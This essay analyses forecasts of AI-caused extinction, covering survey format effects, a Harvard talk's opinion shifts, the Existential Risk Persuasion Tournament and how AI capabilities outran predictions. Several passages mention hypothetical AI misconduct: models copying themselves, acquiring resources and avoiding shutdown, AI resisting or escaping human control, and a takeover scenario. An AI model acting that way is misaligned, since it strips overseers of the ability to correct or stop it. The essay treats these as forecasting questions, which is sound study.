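Estimates can also depend on the format in which people give a probability. The institute surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers debated why people gave lower estimates as odds than as percentages. One thought that people are used to seeing percentages between about 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and odds such as "1 in a million", as in lotteries. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. Another reader suspected that the examples of rare events given with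 the odds had lowered the estimates. He proposed a test that would give people rare examples as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and common ones as odds, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails. If the examples caused the difference, the percentages should then produce the lower estimates.

Neither the 5% nor the 1 in 15 million looks like a settled belief. The lower figure is below the low end of Gregory Lewis's range for a planet-killing asteroid, which is one in 10 million per century, and an asteroid is only one of many ways humanity could end. A critic can quote the higher figure to argue that the public exaggerates the risk, or the lower one to argue that it is complacent.

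The odds format might affect specialists' estimates too. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that even a far smaller effect would matter. The median superforecaster in the institute's tournament estimated a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. If the odds format lowered that estimate by a factor of 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

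### An hour at Harvard

Estimates can also change quickly when people hear an argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if the companies building it went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

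The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each as the estimate, so the median could only move in jumps. Suppose five people say 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%. If one person moves from 50% to 70%, the median rises by 20 points but the average rises by only four. At Harvard the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

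The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half the audience didn't complete both surveys. There was no control group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic instead, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments rather than a wish to go along with the speaker. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

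People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their answer and two lowered it. The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, a large increase after an hour's discussion of something that has never happened. Coleman and colleagues' short lesson on multiplying probability by harm seemed to lower estimates, so public opinion may depend heavily on what people have heard most recently.

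Some critics also worry that talk of extinction crowds out concern about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no sign of this among readers. But they didn't test the effect on politicians' time, and legislatures can't deal with two issues at once as easily as readers can.

### Experts and superforecasters

The best comparison of informed estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters who took part estimated nuclear, biological and AI risks, answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and could earn money by persuading one another. The superforecasters' track records were for events up to two years ahead. The table gives the median estimates, with the AI figures taken from the institute's summary.

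| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points. But the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear war, so the superforecasters were less worried in general. Participants who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Anxiety might explain this pattern, as Verdon would expect, but so might a belief that societies cope badly with shocks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggested the second explanation to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts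 think about existential risks*.

Karger also warned that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that all these numbers could be too high or too low.

The experts were an unusual sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that scientists who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably more open to strange ideas than most scientists.

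Still, the experts' estimates differed from the movement's best-known numbers. Toby Ord had put the existential risk over a century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The experts' estimates were well below his for AI and well above his for nuclear war, although he was estimating a broader category than extinction.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly moved either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that they were right, on questions where they wouldn't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone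 else was about AI in the long run, which is an easy mistake to make if most of your friends are worried.

This is some of the best evidence for the critics' claim that people stop correcting their opinions. It also has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The superforecasters didn't change their minds either, so if the participants were protecting their opinions, both sides were.

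Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. They worked in teams of about a dozen and exchanged written comments, often with people they knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss assumptions properly.

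The institute also asked participants to predict one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. That could mean they understood the arguments better, or only that their own opinions were closer to the average, which made other people's answers easier to guess.

### The first scores

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

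| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would have missed on every one. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, making the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' view. Because they are not independent, the experts' true advantage is much smaller than 65 to 1.

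The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups expected too much of green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected more technological change of every kind, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

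The more worried forecasters were no less accurate than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the broadest version of the critics' charge, because if dwelling on catastrophe had harmed people's judgment in general, they should have made worse forecasts of other things. It doesn't rule out a bias that affects only judgments about catastrophes, and it doesn't support the view that worried people forecast better than others.

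The test was also fairly weak. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster ahead of roughly five-sixths of the others. This is a reason to trust a group's median p(doom) over one person's. But a median only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so any bias the whole group shares will remain.

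A reader of the announcement pointed out that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus, which did well in a separate contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed it because he shared their view.

### Putting the two sides together

The institute's follow-up project gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone, yet the concerned group still ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so this gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts usually are. In the tournament, the median estimates for extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of only about eight.

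Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most participants ended up understanding the other side's arguments well, so he doesn't think more discussion would have brought them together. He had hoped they disagreed about the next few years, because events would then settle the matter. The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. The best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

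One of the questions shows why. Participants considered whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening, so on average they expected the answer to move them by

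0.01 × (1% − 0.1%) = 0.009 percentage points

Even if it did happen, they would still be at a twentieth of the concerned group's estimate.

The two groups agreed about much more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or some other severe and widespread harm within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing. The sceptics seem to expect powerful AI to exist for a long time without causing disaster. Someone who expects that has less reason to support an emergency pause but still has a reason to support safety research.

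A thousand-year forecast is even harder to check than one for 2100, though, and the question about the longer period covered more kinds of harm. Some of the agreement may come from a feeling that almost anything could happen in a thousand years.

### What experts know about each other's subjects

If experts disagree because some of them don't know the arguments, their disagreement should shrink as they learn them. Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives this some support, since those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. He tested familiarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

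The experts fell into two loose camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that thought it might develop drives of its own. The second camp knew more about safety ideas, but the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning.

Many people didn't clearly belong to either camp. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but small.

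Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated. The pattern also differed in the Harvard audience, where people who knew more about the subject were no more worried before the talk than people who knew less. After the talk, they were less worried than the newcomers, because the newcomers had become more worried. Among people who already care enough to attend a lecture, further knowledge may not increase concern.

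### AI has moved faster than most people expected

Like the tournament's forecasters, more recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
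| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters, but he still underestimated them. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated them most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He attributes his own early mistakes partly to doubting that a recent speed-up would last. One wrong assumption like this can make many forecasts wrong, so his examples include fewer independent failures than they seem to.

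Some well-known people who worry about AI made the opposite error and overestimated its progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of an AI takeover and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That is a modest overestimate for a scenario that many people considered wild, and they underestimated revenue. According to Todd, their scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

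They have also changed their forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025. In November 2026, he and his colleagues moved them earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The critics can't fairly say that this group ignores evidence about timing, but forecasts that move so much in a year or two are uncertain.

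The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much slower future. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The condition matters, because an 80% chance that it happens at all and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it does make only

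0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. The panel's definition is demanding as well. A system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could take over research at an AI company years before it met that standard, which explains part of the distance between 2027 and 2050.

The panel may again be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. Its experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could already handle tasks of three hours and six minutes. But over nine months the superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and the two groups' forecasts are now nearly identical.

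### From capabilities to extinction

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's abilities have also underestimated the danger. But p(doom) depends on more than how capable AI becomes. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then

p(doom) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Most of the scored forecasts are about the first of these probabilities, the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100, and the two sides in the follow-up project already nearly agreed on it (88% and 90%). They disagreed about the second, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if powerful AI arrives by then. The concerned group's estimates imply 0.20 / 0.88 ≈ 23%, while the sceptics' imply 0.0012 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow and the sceptics kept their second probability the same, their p(doom) would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

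The second probability depends on whether AI systems would resist control, whether anyone would notice in time and how governments would respond. A mathematics test measures none of these things. Koçak and colleagues found that opponents in the debate rarely disagree about current facts, so another record score is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

Faster progress could still raise the second probability, since it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control AI and governments less time to prepare. Sceptics who were counting on having decades for this should now be more worried, unless they also think that AI will remain an obedient tool however clever it gets. Verdon would welcome faster progress, and someone who shares his hopes can treat each new record as further evidence of AI's benefits.

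AI's effects on the wider world have also been much closer to expectations than its test scores have. Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Sceptics can cite this as an example of great ability that has not yet changed society very much. The comparison with catastrophic risk is only partial, because a business has to adopt AI before AI can affect its output, whereas a system that escaped human control wouldn't need anyone to adopt it.

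The next tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on capabilities, but nobody will know whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of extinction risk.
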